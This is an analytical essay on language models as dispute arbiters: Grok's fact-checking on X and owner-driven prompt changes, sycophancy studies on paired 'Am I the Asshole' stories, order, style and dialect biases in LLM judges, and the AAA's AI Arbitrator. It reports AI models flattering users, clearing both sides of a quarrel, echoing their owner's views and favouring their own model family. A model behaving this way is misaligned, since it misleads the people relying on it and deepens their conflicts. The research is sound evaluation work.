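Elon Musk owns both the social network X and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok. X users can tag Grok in a public conversation to get a reply, and many do so during an argument. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied 41,735 of these exchanges from August to November 2025. In about 11%, users treated Grok as a "truth arbiter" on a disputed matter, and in about 19% they wanted it to back their own side. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days,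 so its verdicts mostly reached the people already arguing.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true or correct. Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity. Wack and Warren report that the researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. An earlier version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

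While people were relying on these verdicts, xAI kept changing Grok's instructions. In May 2025, Grok's replies began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification", according to Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for about a week.

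The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts. One question, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok responded that it could not answer without "neutral statistics". Under the July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Two users arguing about this could have got no ruling in May and a ruling in favor of one of them in July, although the record of violence since 2016 had barely changed.

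By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025), so xAI did not precisely control the result. A business version of Grok, which runs without these added instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant, so pinning the model version would not have prevented it.

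Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's opinions. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI appears to have removed this behaviour by quietly updating the system prompt.

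Musk's fixes were not neutral rules in Stone Sweet's sense, because he intervened after seeing which answer Grok gave. Even if the new answer had been more accurate, a user who lost an argument because of it could fairly object that Musk had seen the first verdict and asked for a different one. xAI publishes its system prompts, which helps outsiders see what has changed, but few people in an argument will read them. Wack and Warren also found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had little chance of telling whether a verdict came from new evidence or new instructions.

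A study from October 2026 shows how far apart two leading models are politically after pressure from owners and governments. The design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten, more than a year after the federal policy on neutrality.

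OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A forum would use the developer interface too, so this reply does little to reduce the concern. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its preference depended heavily on what it found online. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra, hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok. Recommending a candidate differs from deciding a dispute, and a model that has to choose may show a preference that would not affect its rulings. Still, a forum could not safely assume that either model would be even-handed in a dispute about party politics.

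### When an update is a correction

Vendors have a good reason to keep updating their models. If Jigsaw had frozen Perspective at its launch, the classifier would still have its early bias against words such as "gay". People also invent new slurs and coded insults, which an old classifier can't recognise. Old models get recent facts wrong too. Mei and colleagues found that users' debates with Grok often began when it lacked information about current events. A party who loses a dispute because the model was trained before last month's ceasefire has a legitimate grievance.

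This defence works best for facts and vocabulary. It is weaker when an update changes how strictly a model treats swearing, or whose account it favours when the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, as happened between two versions of Claude. On those questions, the vendor has no better claim to be right than the forum does. One round of retraining can make both kinds of change, and vendors can call either kind a fix. xAI was correcting an error when it stopped Grok from praising Hitler, but Musk also used the word "fix" when he disliked an opinion.

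The need for corrections doesn't justify making them secretly. Jigsaw could say that its updates were too frequent to announce each one, and few forum owners would read a weekly notice. Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the disclosure to the size of the change. Under their proposal, a vendor would log any change to a system prompt, filter or routing rule. It would update its documentation if answers to a fixed set of questions drifted past a threshold, and repeat its full safety evaluation if the model's abilities or refusals changed substantially. Abraham and Bucknall concede that someone has to choose the thresholds, and that vendors might keep the test answers stable while the model's other answers changed.

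### Testing the next version on old cases

Pinning and advance notice are useful mainly because they give a forum time to run a regression test, in which it runs past cases through the new version before adopting it and checks which rulings change. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar check for rankings like HELM, which would rescore a fixed set of texts whenever a new model was added. If the scores had changed, every earlier model would need rescoring.

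The test set has to be fairly large. Suppose an update reverses 2% of a forum's rulings. A random set of 50 old comments has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing none of the reversed ones. With 200 comments, the chance falls below 2%. The test could still miss a change confined to one subject, like GPT-4.1's sudden caution about Israel, so the set needs several comments on every subject that members regularly fight about. The forum should also run the old version twice to see how many rulings change by chance.

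Moderators can then read the rulings that changed and decide whether the new version is correcting mistakes or applying a different standard. If they adopt it, they can announce a start date and let the old version finish the cases already open. This returns the decision to the forum and takes perhaps a day's work per update. The testing may need the vendor's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors have terms that forbid or could discourage outside testing. Most of these clauses are about competing products, but Cohere's covers "any other benchmarking", so a forum would be wise to negotiate a right to test in its contract.

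None of this helps for long if the vendor retires the pinned version. A forum can avoid that by downloading an open-weight model and running its own copy, which no vendor can withdraw or retrain. Renting the same model from a hosting company appears to give much less protection, given the 34 suspected changes to hosted open-weight models. One host, Replicate, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are still getting an identical copy.

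A forum that runs its own model has to pay for the hardware and decide when the model is too old. It can also change the rules quietly. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track versions of policy prompts no more carefully than vendors tracked versions of models. If a moderator rewrites the prompt without telling the members, they are in the same position as the forum was with Jigsaw.

### Appeals after the model is gone

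Suppose Perspective flags the affectionate swear word on December 20, 2026, a moderator removes the comment, and the member appeals in January. By then nobody can rerun the classifier. The forum could run the comment through its new model, but that would be a new decision under a different standard. If the new model also flagged the comment, the member still wouldn't know whether the first ruling was sound, and if it didn't, the new model might only be more lenient.

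To decide an appeal, a human reviewer needs the comment, the conversation around it, the rule in force at the time and any reasons given for the removal. A forum that saves these, along with the score, the threshold and the model version, can still hear the appeal properly without the old classifier. In most single cases, rerunning the model would add little, since it would show only whether the model gives the same result again.

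The loss is more serious for a member who claims that the classifier was biased against people like him. To test that claim, someone has to run the classifier on many pairs of comments that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention. The archived scores may help if they include suitable comments, but nobody can score a new pair. A forum could reduce this problem by choosing a model that will stay available for as long as members can appeal.

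A hosting company sometimes keeps a model running after its maker has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until September 10, which would have given a forum another 143 days to test a complaint. However, Amazon's service may run the model with different filters and settings, so the forum might not be testing exactly the system that made the ruling.

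## Does the model treat both sides alike?

A person who thinks a model is biased against people like him will want to know whether it would have treated someone else the same way. Even a model with no prior connection to either party may favour whoever describes the dispute to it, whoever writes the better submission, or people who speak in a certain way. A company that is often in disputes may also be able to pick a model that tends to rule for companies.

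### When each side asks separately

People often describe a quarrel to a chatbot on their own, so the model gets only one account. The danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then read the two versions separately and had to answer whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for a small Llama model.

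Newer models still do this. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of these pairs to four models, using both the interface for developers and the consumer chatbot. The table gives the share of quarrels in which each model cleared both sides:

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
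| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Klem and Peters suspect that vendors tell their consumer chatbots to be warm, but they could not test this, and DeepSeek's result went in the opposite direction. Because of the gap between the chatbot and the developer interface, a forum's administrators also can't judge a model by trying the chatbot at home, since their software would use the developer interface.

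One of the pairs concerns a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner first. In the mother's version, she went for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. The model found neither of them at fault. If they had asked on the same evening and then compared replies, the teenager might have read that a parent should sort out dinner before going out, and the mother that a 15-year-old can make their own. Either reply would be sensible advice on its own, but the two together would leave the dispute unsettled, with each person believing that an impartial judge agrees with them. A neighbour who had heard both stories would at least remember what she told the teenager when she answered the mother.

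These rates probably overstate the inconsistency. The models could not answer that nobody was at fault, so a model that thought both people had behaved reasonably would also have cleared both. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If a story leaves out the worst thing someone did, a model that clears them may be judging correctly on what it has read. But people in real quarrels leave out their worst acts too, which is a good reason not to let a model rule on one side's account alone. Neither problem explains why ChatGPT cleared both sides more than twice as often in its consumer version, since the stories were the same.

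Cheng and colleagues also scored how validating and indirect the models' replies were. *FIGS* (2026) objects that those scores count ordinary warmth as sycophancy, but accepts that the paired stories are a more direct test.

Sycophancy can also make a dispute harder to settle. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its replies higher. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, it made no significant difference whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. According to the 2025 preprint, the sycophantic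 replies also mentioned the other person less often. A biased adviser can therefore seem more legitimate than a fair one, at least to the people it favours.

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training that rewards the replies people prefer. In the preference data that *ELEPHANT* examined, the preferred replies were more validating. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. After learning from example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. If larger models develop in the same way, the vendor's choice of examples affects sycophancy more than users' taste for flattery does.

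The deployer's choice of persona also affects the verdict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model with a strongly sycophantic persona cleared both sides in 998 of the 1,591 quarrels. A mediation service that wants its chatbot to sound supportive should first test it on the paired stories.

However, models don't simply believe whatever a narrator claims. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences to the Reddit quarrels they tested, a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often led models to blame the narrator more. Models also put more blame on narrators who admitted having reacted the same way before. Past behaviour can be relevant evidence, but a model given only one side will then judge a person who admits it more harshly than one who doesn't mention it.

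### Order, length and polish

When a model gets both accounts at once, one still has to come first, and the order can change the verdict even in simple tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the better of two summaries and then chose again with the order reversed. Depending on the model, 24% to 53% of the verdicts favored the same position both times, regardless of which summary was there. More capable models do better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts for a very small Qwen model and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. A deployer could run each dispute in both orders and send it to a person if the winner changed, which would happen in about one dispute in seven at MiniMax's rate.

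The way a submission looks may matter even more than its position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured five models' preferences and found scores of 0.10 to 0.76 for style but no more than 0.04 for position. The low position scores don't necessarily contradict the other studies, because a model that favours the first answer in some cases and the second in others will show little average preference, even if changing the order changes many verdicts. Three of the models preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

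The buyer of the late parcel might type three lines on her phone, while the seller's lawyers send four pages with headings and references. Some models would give the seller an advantage before the delay was considered, while with Claude the length might count slightly against him. The buyer has no way to know which kind of model she is writing for. Checking the references would help, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both models and human judges.

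People without lawyers are at a disadvantage with human judges as well. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which lawyers and members of the public drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges rated the public's claims lower without knowing who had written them. The judges rated the drafting and did not decide who should win, but members of the public were also worse at reporting the legally relevant details.

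AI could in principle close this gap by helping people write. But *The New Pro Se* (2026), which studied federal complaints by people without lawyers, found that those that appeared to be AI-written contained more citations and did worse in court. It offers one possible explanation, that chatbots had persuaded people that their weak claims were strong. If so, sycophancy before a dispute leads people to bring cases to court that they would otherwise have dropped.

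Drafting with AI could also introduce a new bias. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), model judges tended to favour writing by their own model family, though Claude Sonnet was an exception. They also gave higher scores to text labelled with a human name. The texts were harmless briefs, not legal submissions. Still, a seller who knew which model would decide the dispute might gain an advantage by having a model from the same family write his case and submitting it under his own name.

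### Who is speaking

A model may treat the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had models classify 3,000 sentences from online discussions as hateful or not. They then added a phrase identifying the speaker as British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African American, or had a language model rewrite the sentence in the matching dialect.

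Naming the speaker's ethnicity changed about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's rulings, and dialect changed 8% to 11%. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, ethnicity changed 10% to 13% of rulings and dialect changed 20% to 23%. These results are out of date because all the models are from 2024 or earlier, and the larger, newer models among them changed their rulings less often.

The direction of the changed rulings is more worrying than their number. When a model had found the original sentence harmless, it was more likely to label the African American and Jamaican versions "hateful" than the other versions. The number of changes alone does not show prejudice, since British markers changed about as many rulings as the others did.

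Some changes in the rulings were reasonable, because the rewriting sometimes altered the meaning. The British version of one sentence about wanting to shoot children expressed a wish for a "good ol' fashioned British bashing" instead. In 372 cases, the rewriting model produced a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence. A better test would use real speakers of each dialect, and would classify the original sentences twice to see how many rulings change by chance.

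Hiding the speaker's identity from the model makes sense in a refund claim, where identity should never matter. On a forum, a model that knows nothing about the speaker may mistake a reclaimed slur or a friendly swear word for an insult. The forum could describe the relationship between two people to the model without naming them, but removing dialect from a comment would require rewriting it.

### When one side picks the model

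A customer with one claim against a company has little chance to learn how a model tends to rule, but the company can run thousands of old claims through several models and compare the results. The Kleros researchers, writing for Wolters Kluwer, argue that a company would then have "every incentive" to name the most favourable version in its contracts.

In the experiment, customers won 14 of the 99 claims under one version of Claude and 5 under the other. If a company faced 10,000 claims a year, each worth $60, and could choose between two versions that differed as much, choosing the one less favorable to customers would reduce the number of successful claims by about 900 and save the company roughly $55,000 a year. Because every customer would get the same model and the same instructions, and each ruling might come with good reasons, nobody could detect the unfairness by inspecting a single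 case.

The researchers give no example of a company that has done this. A low win rate for customers isn't proof of bias either, since most of their claims may have been weak.

Parties already study human arbitrators' reputations and past decisions before choosing one. One proposal is to adapt the safeguards that arbitration developed in response, including lists of approved models, disclosure of the exact version, and a right to challenge a model with a known leaning. Disclosure alone would do little for a customer who sees "Opus 4.8" in a contract and doesn't know what it implies. An approved list would be more useful if whoever kept it also published how often each version ruled for customers on the same set of old claims.

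### The case for models

Human judges have biases that a model can avoid. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reviews research showing that attractive defendants have received lighter outcomes in criminal cases, and that how trustworthy people's faces looked predicted whether they were sentenced to death or to life in prison. In asylum cases, judges were less likely to approve an application if they had just approved another.

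A model that reads only text cannot see anyone's face. If it starts each case from scratch, the previous case cannot affect it. It doesn't get tired, has no friends on the forum, and receives the same instructions for everyone. These are advantages, especially over a moderator who has to judge a friend's comment at the end of a long shift.

Whether a model treats both sides alike depends mostly on how the deployer sets it up. One review mentions models that, when given images, attributed better qualities to beautified faces in more than 80% of relevant scenarios. Identical instructions don't compensate for unequal submissions from the two sides. A model may have no personal ties to either side, but its vendor has interests and opinions, as Musk's changes to Grok showed.

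Some vendors also test their models for political even-handedness. Anthropic, for example, has published a test that compares a model's replies to paired requests on the same issue, one from each political side. A good result should reassure forum members who fear that the model will help only their opponents.

Tests of political even-handedness reward a model for treating each side equally well when they ask separately. A model that tells both a mother and her teenager that they are right fully meets that standard. Settling a dispute requires choosing between the parties, and a model that writes equally good essays for both can still strongly favor one when it has to choose. Political tests also leave out the differences between parties that matter in most ordinary disputes, such as when one is a company and the other its customer, or when one writes fluently and the other clumsily.

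### What a shared file would fix

Suppose the buyer and seller each submit an account of the late parcel, each can read and answer the other's, and the model receives everything in one file. This should remove much of the advantage a party has when only that party tells the story. The model is no longer responding to a single user, whose side it might favor, and each party can supply what the other left out.

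A model needs both people's accounts of a dispute, even if one person's account is worded neutrally. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the one-sided stories from *ELEPHANT* in the third person, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for one of the larger Llama models rose from 67% to 68%.

A shared file does not remove the effect of which side the model reads first, so the deployer would still need to run the dispute twice, swapping the order. *Judging the Judges* found that a position-swapping method made three models less accurate on a deliberately difficult test. When the two runs disagree, referring the case to a person is therefore safer than combining the verdicts automatically.

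A form with the same questions and word limit for both parties would reduce differences in length and polish. It could ask for the promised date, the actual date and what the delay cost, details that people without lawyers tend to omit or bury. Shorter answers would also leave less room for dialect to affect the ruling, although the deployer should still test for that by rerunning old cases with the dialect changed. A forum would struggle to do all this for every flagged comment, but it could for appeals.

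None of these steps would stop a company from choosing a model that favours it. The buyer could read every page of the file, answer every point and still lose because of the model the seller chose before she ordered the parcel. To prevent that, someone independent has to choose the model, or the buyer needs a real chance to refuse it.

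## Does agreeing in advance to an AI arbitrator make its ruling binding?

If a buyer has a real chance to refuse the seller's model but accepts it, her agreement might give the model a right to decide her case, which accuracy cannot. Agreement already has this effect in arbitration, where two parties choose to have a private person settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the result even if that person made a mistake about the law. If the same reasoning covers AI, one clause in a contract could make a model's ruling as binding as a human arbitrator's. Most online dispute resolution, however, has helped people settle, with a person deciding the case if they don't.

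### From eBay to public tribunals

eBay built one of the first large systems. A buyer who complains about an item starts with a structured online exchange with the seller, in which the software sorts the complaint and suggests ways to resolve it. If that fails, eBay decides who gets the money. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, reported in *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015) that eBay's traders resolved about 60 million disagreements a year online. Colin Rule, who used to run the system, has said that about 90% of them needed no human staff.

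These figures show that people will use such a system, but not that they find the results fair. eBay also had advantages that few other deployers have. It could see the listing and the payment, refund the buyer at the seller's expense, and suspend anyone who misbehaved. Sellers had agreed to this in the terms of service, but those who disliked a decision could escape the system only by leaving eBay, where they earned their living.

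British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, brought a similar sequence into the public justice system. An online questionnaire explains the law and the options, the parties try to negotiate, and a case manager helps them look for an agreement. If they find none, a human tribunal member decides, with no role for the software, and the winner can enforce the decision through the courts. The tribunal can rule against someone who never agreed to use it because a legislature gave it that power, so it holds an office in Stone Sweet's sense.

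A system that requires both sides' consent may be legitimate but settle very few disputes. The European Union's platform for consumer disputes passed complaints to approved dispute bodies only if the trader agreed, and few traders did. The EU closed it in July 2025, after the European Commission found that it led to only about 200 cases a year across the EU.

### Models as mediators

Language models fit most easily into the middle of this sequence, where someone has to suggest terms that both sides might accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for example, drafts statements of common ground for small groups. Each member writes an opinion on a public question. The model then drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one likely to have the widest support. The members criticise it, and the model revises it. *AI can help humans find common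 ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the main comparison, participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, and the participants had only their opinions at stake, unlike two neighbours who have to agree on how much each will pay for a fence.

In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 disputes and had both language models and people choose how a mediator should intervene and write a suitable message. Evaluators who didn't know which responses came from models rated the models' choice of intervention as equal to or better than the people's in 62% of cases, and their messages as equal to or better in 84%.

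The 62% includes ties, so it doesn't show that the models chose better overall. The people's choice was better in the other 38%, so if 24% of all cases were ties, the models and the people would have done equally well. The result for the messages is stronger, since the people wrote the better one in only 16% of cases. Neither figure shows whether real disputes would have settled.

A deployer can justify using a model as a mediator on fairly thin evidence, because a bad proposal usually wastes only a few minutes of the parties' time. They can read the terms before accepting them, and a settlement binds them because they agreed to what it says. A signed lease, for example, binds a tenant whether or not the author of the template had authority over her. A decision, by contrast, has to bind even someone who thinks it is wrong, so whoever makes it must already have the right to decide before anyone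 knows the outcome.

This difference shrinks when refusing a proposal is expensive. Suppose a mediating model proposes $1,500 to settle a $4,000 claim, and arbitration would cost the claimant $2,500. Even if she were certain to win, she would end up with the same $1,500 unless the arbitrator made the other side repay the fee. Her acceptance would therefore be weak evidence that the proposal was fair.

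### A draft by AI, signed by a person

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has administered arbitrations since 1926, now uses AI to arbitrate disputes, which goes further than mediation. Its AI Arbitrator opened on November 3, 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association has since added commercial cases.

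The system runs on OpenAI's models, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). The association developed it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *International Arbitration* (2026). OpenAI is therefore the vendor and the association the deployer, but the association also shaped the standard the system applies by choosing its own arbitrators' past decisions as examples.

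A builder might reasonably prefer that standard to an AI company's general views, since it comes from people who know the trade. But Gorer (*AI Arbitration*, 2026) points out that awards are often confidential, so the collection may be incomplete or selective. If past arbitrators tended to favour certain contract clauses, the system could repeat that preference in later drafts, and few outsiders could check whether it had.

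Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes through these steps:

1. **Agreement.** The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to accept the process. If he refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract provides for it.
2. **Submissions.** Each side files its arguments and evidence, and the claimant can reply. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what is in these submissions.
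3. **Feedback.** The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. **Choice of the human.** The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any connection with the parties, and the association replaces her if a party objects that she is biased or unfit.
5. **Draft.** The AI writes a draft award with brief reasons, which may set damages and divide the costs.
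6. **Signature.** The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. Once she signs it, she can correct slips such as a wrong total but can't reconsider who should have won.

In practice, the human arbitrator starts work before the AI has written a full draft. Feiner describes her clicking through screens where she confirms or edits the key issues and comments on the AI's analysis of each one. The AI then writes the award from that analysis. This gives her several chances to catch a mistake, although the AI has already organised the case by the time she sees it.

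When both parties choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, they consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which is much more than a summary, and to a human reviewing and finalizing it. The association attaches great importance to the human review. *The AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the human remains responsible for the award because AI lacks the professional responsibility of a human neutral.

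It is hard to find out how much the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft. The parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues, according to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's web page for the product. Under the rules, they also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in court. A losing builder who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft after a quick glance therefore has almost no way to prove it. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know, case by case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Publishing even the overall rate at which arbitrators overturn the AI's decisions would help, and it wouldn't breach anyone's confidentiality.

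The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human. If so, a fair number of drafts should change. But Gorer warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors. An arbitrator might disagree with the AI's conclusion when working from her own notes, but sign it if she saw it first in a tidy draft. She also has only five business days after the feedback stage ends to issue the award, though that may be plenty for a small dispute over an unpaid invoice.

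The AI also chooses the person who will check its work, which is odd. Nothing suggests that it favours lenient reviewers, but the association could remove any doubt by choosing a qualified arbitrator at random.

### Faster and cheaper, on the association's figures

The association puts the time saved at 20% to 25% and the cost saved at 35% to 45%. It published nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the AI Arbitrator opened, and attributed them to early testing, so they don't show how real cases went.

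Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives a second estimate, the association's projection that cases which used to take 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45. Using the midpoints of those ranges, that is a cut of about 44%, roughly twice the advertised saving.

The deadlines also limit how much the AI can speed up a case, because it has to wait for the parties to file. The respondent has ten business days to answer the claim. The claimant's submission, the respondent's submission and the claimant's reply can each take another ten, and the award can take five. If everyone uses the full time, a case without a counterclaim lasts at least nine weeks, or 63 days, not counting the feedback stage. To finish a case within 30 to 45 days of the initial filing, the parties would have to submit their documents early.

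As of March 2026, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator had not produced its first award. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that same month that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to use it. The association's product page does not list how many cases the tool has helped to decide, so there is still no public record from which to judge its awards.

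The reluctance is understandable, since the side that expects to win on paper has reason to want a quick decision and the other side has reason to refuse. A lawyer who recommends the AI and loses would also have to explain why they didn't recommend ordinary arbitration, which is normal practice. The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction based on that party's own submission. Quinn Emanuel notes that it uses the same analytical reasoning, so people can try the system at low risk. A firm with many disputes could also use it to learn how the AI treats a particular clause before deciding when to opt in.

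The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for version 1.6, from July 2026, describe a working product with ordinary software faults. It handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. One of the faults the update fixed had let arbitrators start setting the amount of the award before they finished the required feedback on the key issues, so human oversight had depended partly on whether a button worked. In some cases, the system could still wrongly indicate to the arbitrator that a claimant had filed no position statement. The association asks anyone affected to contact it so it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

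Before this release, the filing form selected a binding award by default, so a user who missed the setting would have agreed to give up most of her right to go to court. Users now have to choose between a binding award and an advisory one, which the parties may ignore.

For two construction firms with lawyers, though, this consent is about as strong as it can be. They can agree after the dispute has begun, when they know what is at stake, and either can insist on a human arbitrator instead. The association expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes, where the parties are much less evenly matched.

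### The case for letting the model decide alone

Broyde and Mei (2024) argue in *Don't Kill the Baby!* that the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 US law that makes arbitration agreements enforceable, lets parties choose an AI arbitrator instead of a human by contract. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically says to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. If those terms name a model, a court that refused to enforce its award would be overriding the parties' choice.

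This argument builds on freedoms people already have. Two neighbours can settle a dispute on any lawful terms they like, including by tossing a coin or by letting an engineer, a rabbi or a mutual friend with no legal training decide. Unlike the parents in Judge Shull's court, neighbours who chose to toss a coin would have no complaint about it. Consent can therefore excuse a procedure that would be outrageous if the state imposed it, and a good model is a much better way to settle a dispute than a coin toss.

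*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) presents the case of the makers of Arbitrus, a fully automated arbitration system. They describe automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. The low price matters for small claims. A customer with a disputed $60 card charge will not pay $2,500 for arbitration, and even an hour of an arbitrator's time could cost more than the claim is worth. If every award needs a human signature, she may realistically get no hearing at all.

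Predictability also helps before any hearing, because two sides who can work out what the arbitrator will award can usually settle for about that amount and save the fee. But this requires that the model not change between the signing of the contract and the dispute, and that both sides be able to test it, which a customer with a single claim can rarely do.

The article's argument depends on people being free to refuse, so it is strange that it opens with a quotation from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, in which machines run society and "no one can stop them".

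### What a signature leaves unsettled

Many people who agree to arbitration have only clicked through a standard contract, and American courts generally enforce the arbitration clauses in such contracts. Customers who accept an AI arbitrator this way consent as much as they would to a human one, but that consent is weak in both cases. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers for workers already regard employment arbitration as tilted toward employers.

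The National Arbitration Forum's history predates AI arbitration, but it is a warning about agreeing to an arbitrator in advance. American credit card companies and other lenders named the forum in their customer contracts, so customers had technically consented to an arbitrator that the companies had chosen. It handled huge numbers of debt claims. In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued it, alleging that it had hidden its financial ties to the debt collection industry. Within days, it agreed to stop taking consumer cases.

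European law is more protective of consumers. Under the EU's 2013 directive on consumer dispute resolution, an agreement made before a dispute arises does not bind a consumer if it would deprive her of the right to go to court. A checkout clause naming an AI arbitrator would therefore not prevent her from suing.

Some legal systems also require the arbitrator to be human. France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve in a domestic arbitration. The American Act has no explicit rule on this, but its drafters almost certainly didn't have software in mind, and Schmitz considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. In January 2026, the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban could conflict with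 the federal Act, so such a ban might not settle the question.

An award must meet further requirements to be enforced in another country. The New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards, covers awards "made by arbitrators" and lets a court refuse to enforce one that violates its country's public policy. The law firm Akin Gump thinks a human signature reduces the risk of a successful challenge over whether an arbitrator made the award, but may not eliminate it. The firm advises parties to check the law in any country where they might need to collect the money.

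If a court decided that a model can't be an arbitrator, its ruling might still bind the parties by contract, though not as an enforceable arbitration award. The winner could argue that the loser had promised to pay whatever the model decided. But she would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, and the loser could use the usual defences, such as that the term was unfair. The parties would lose much of the speed and low cost that had made the model attractive.

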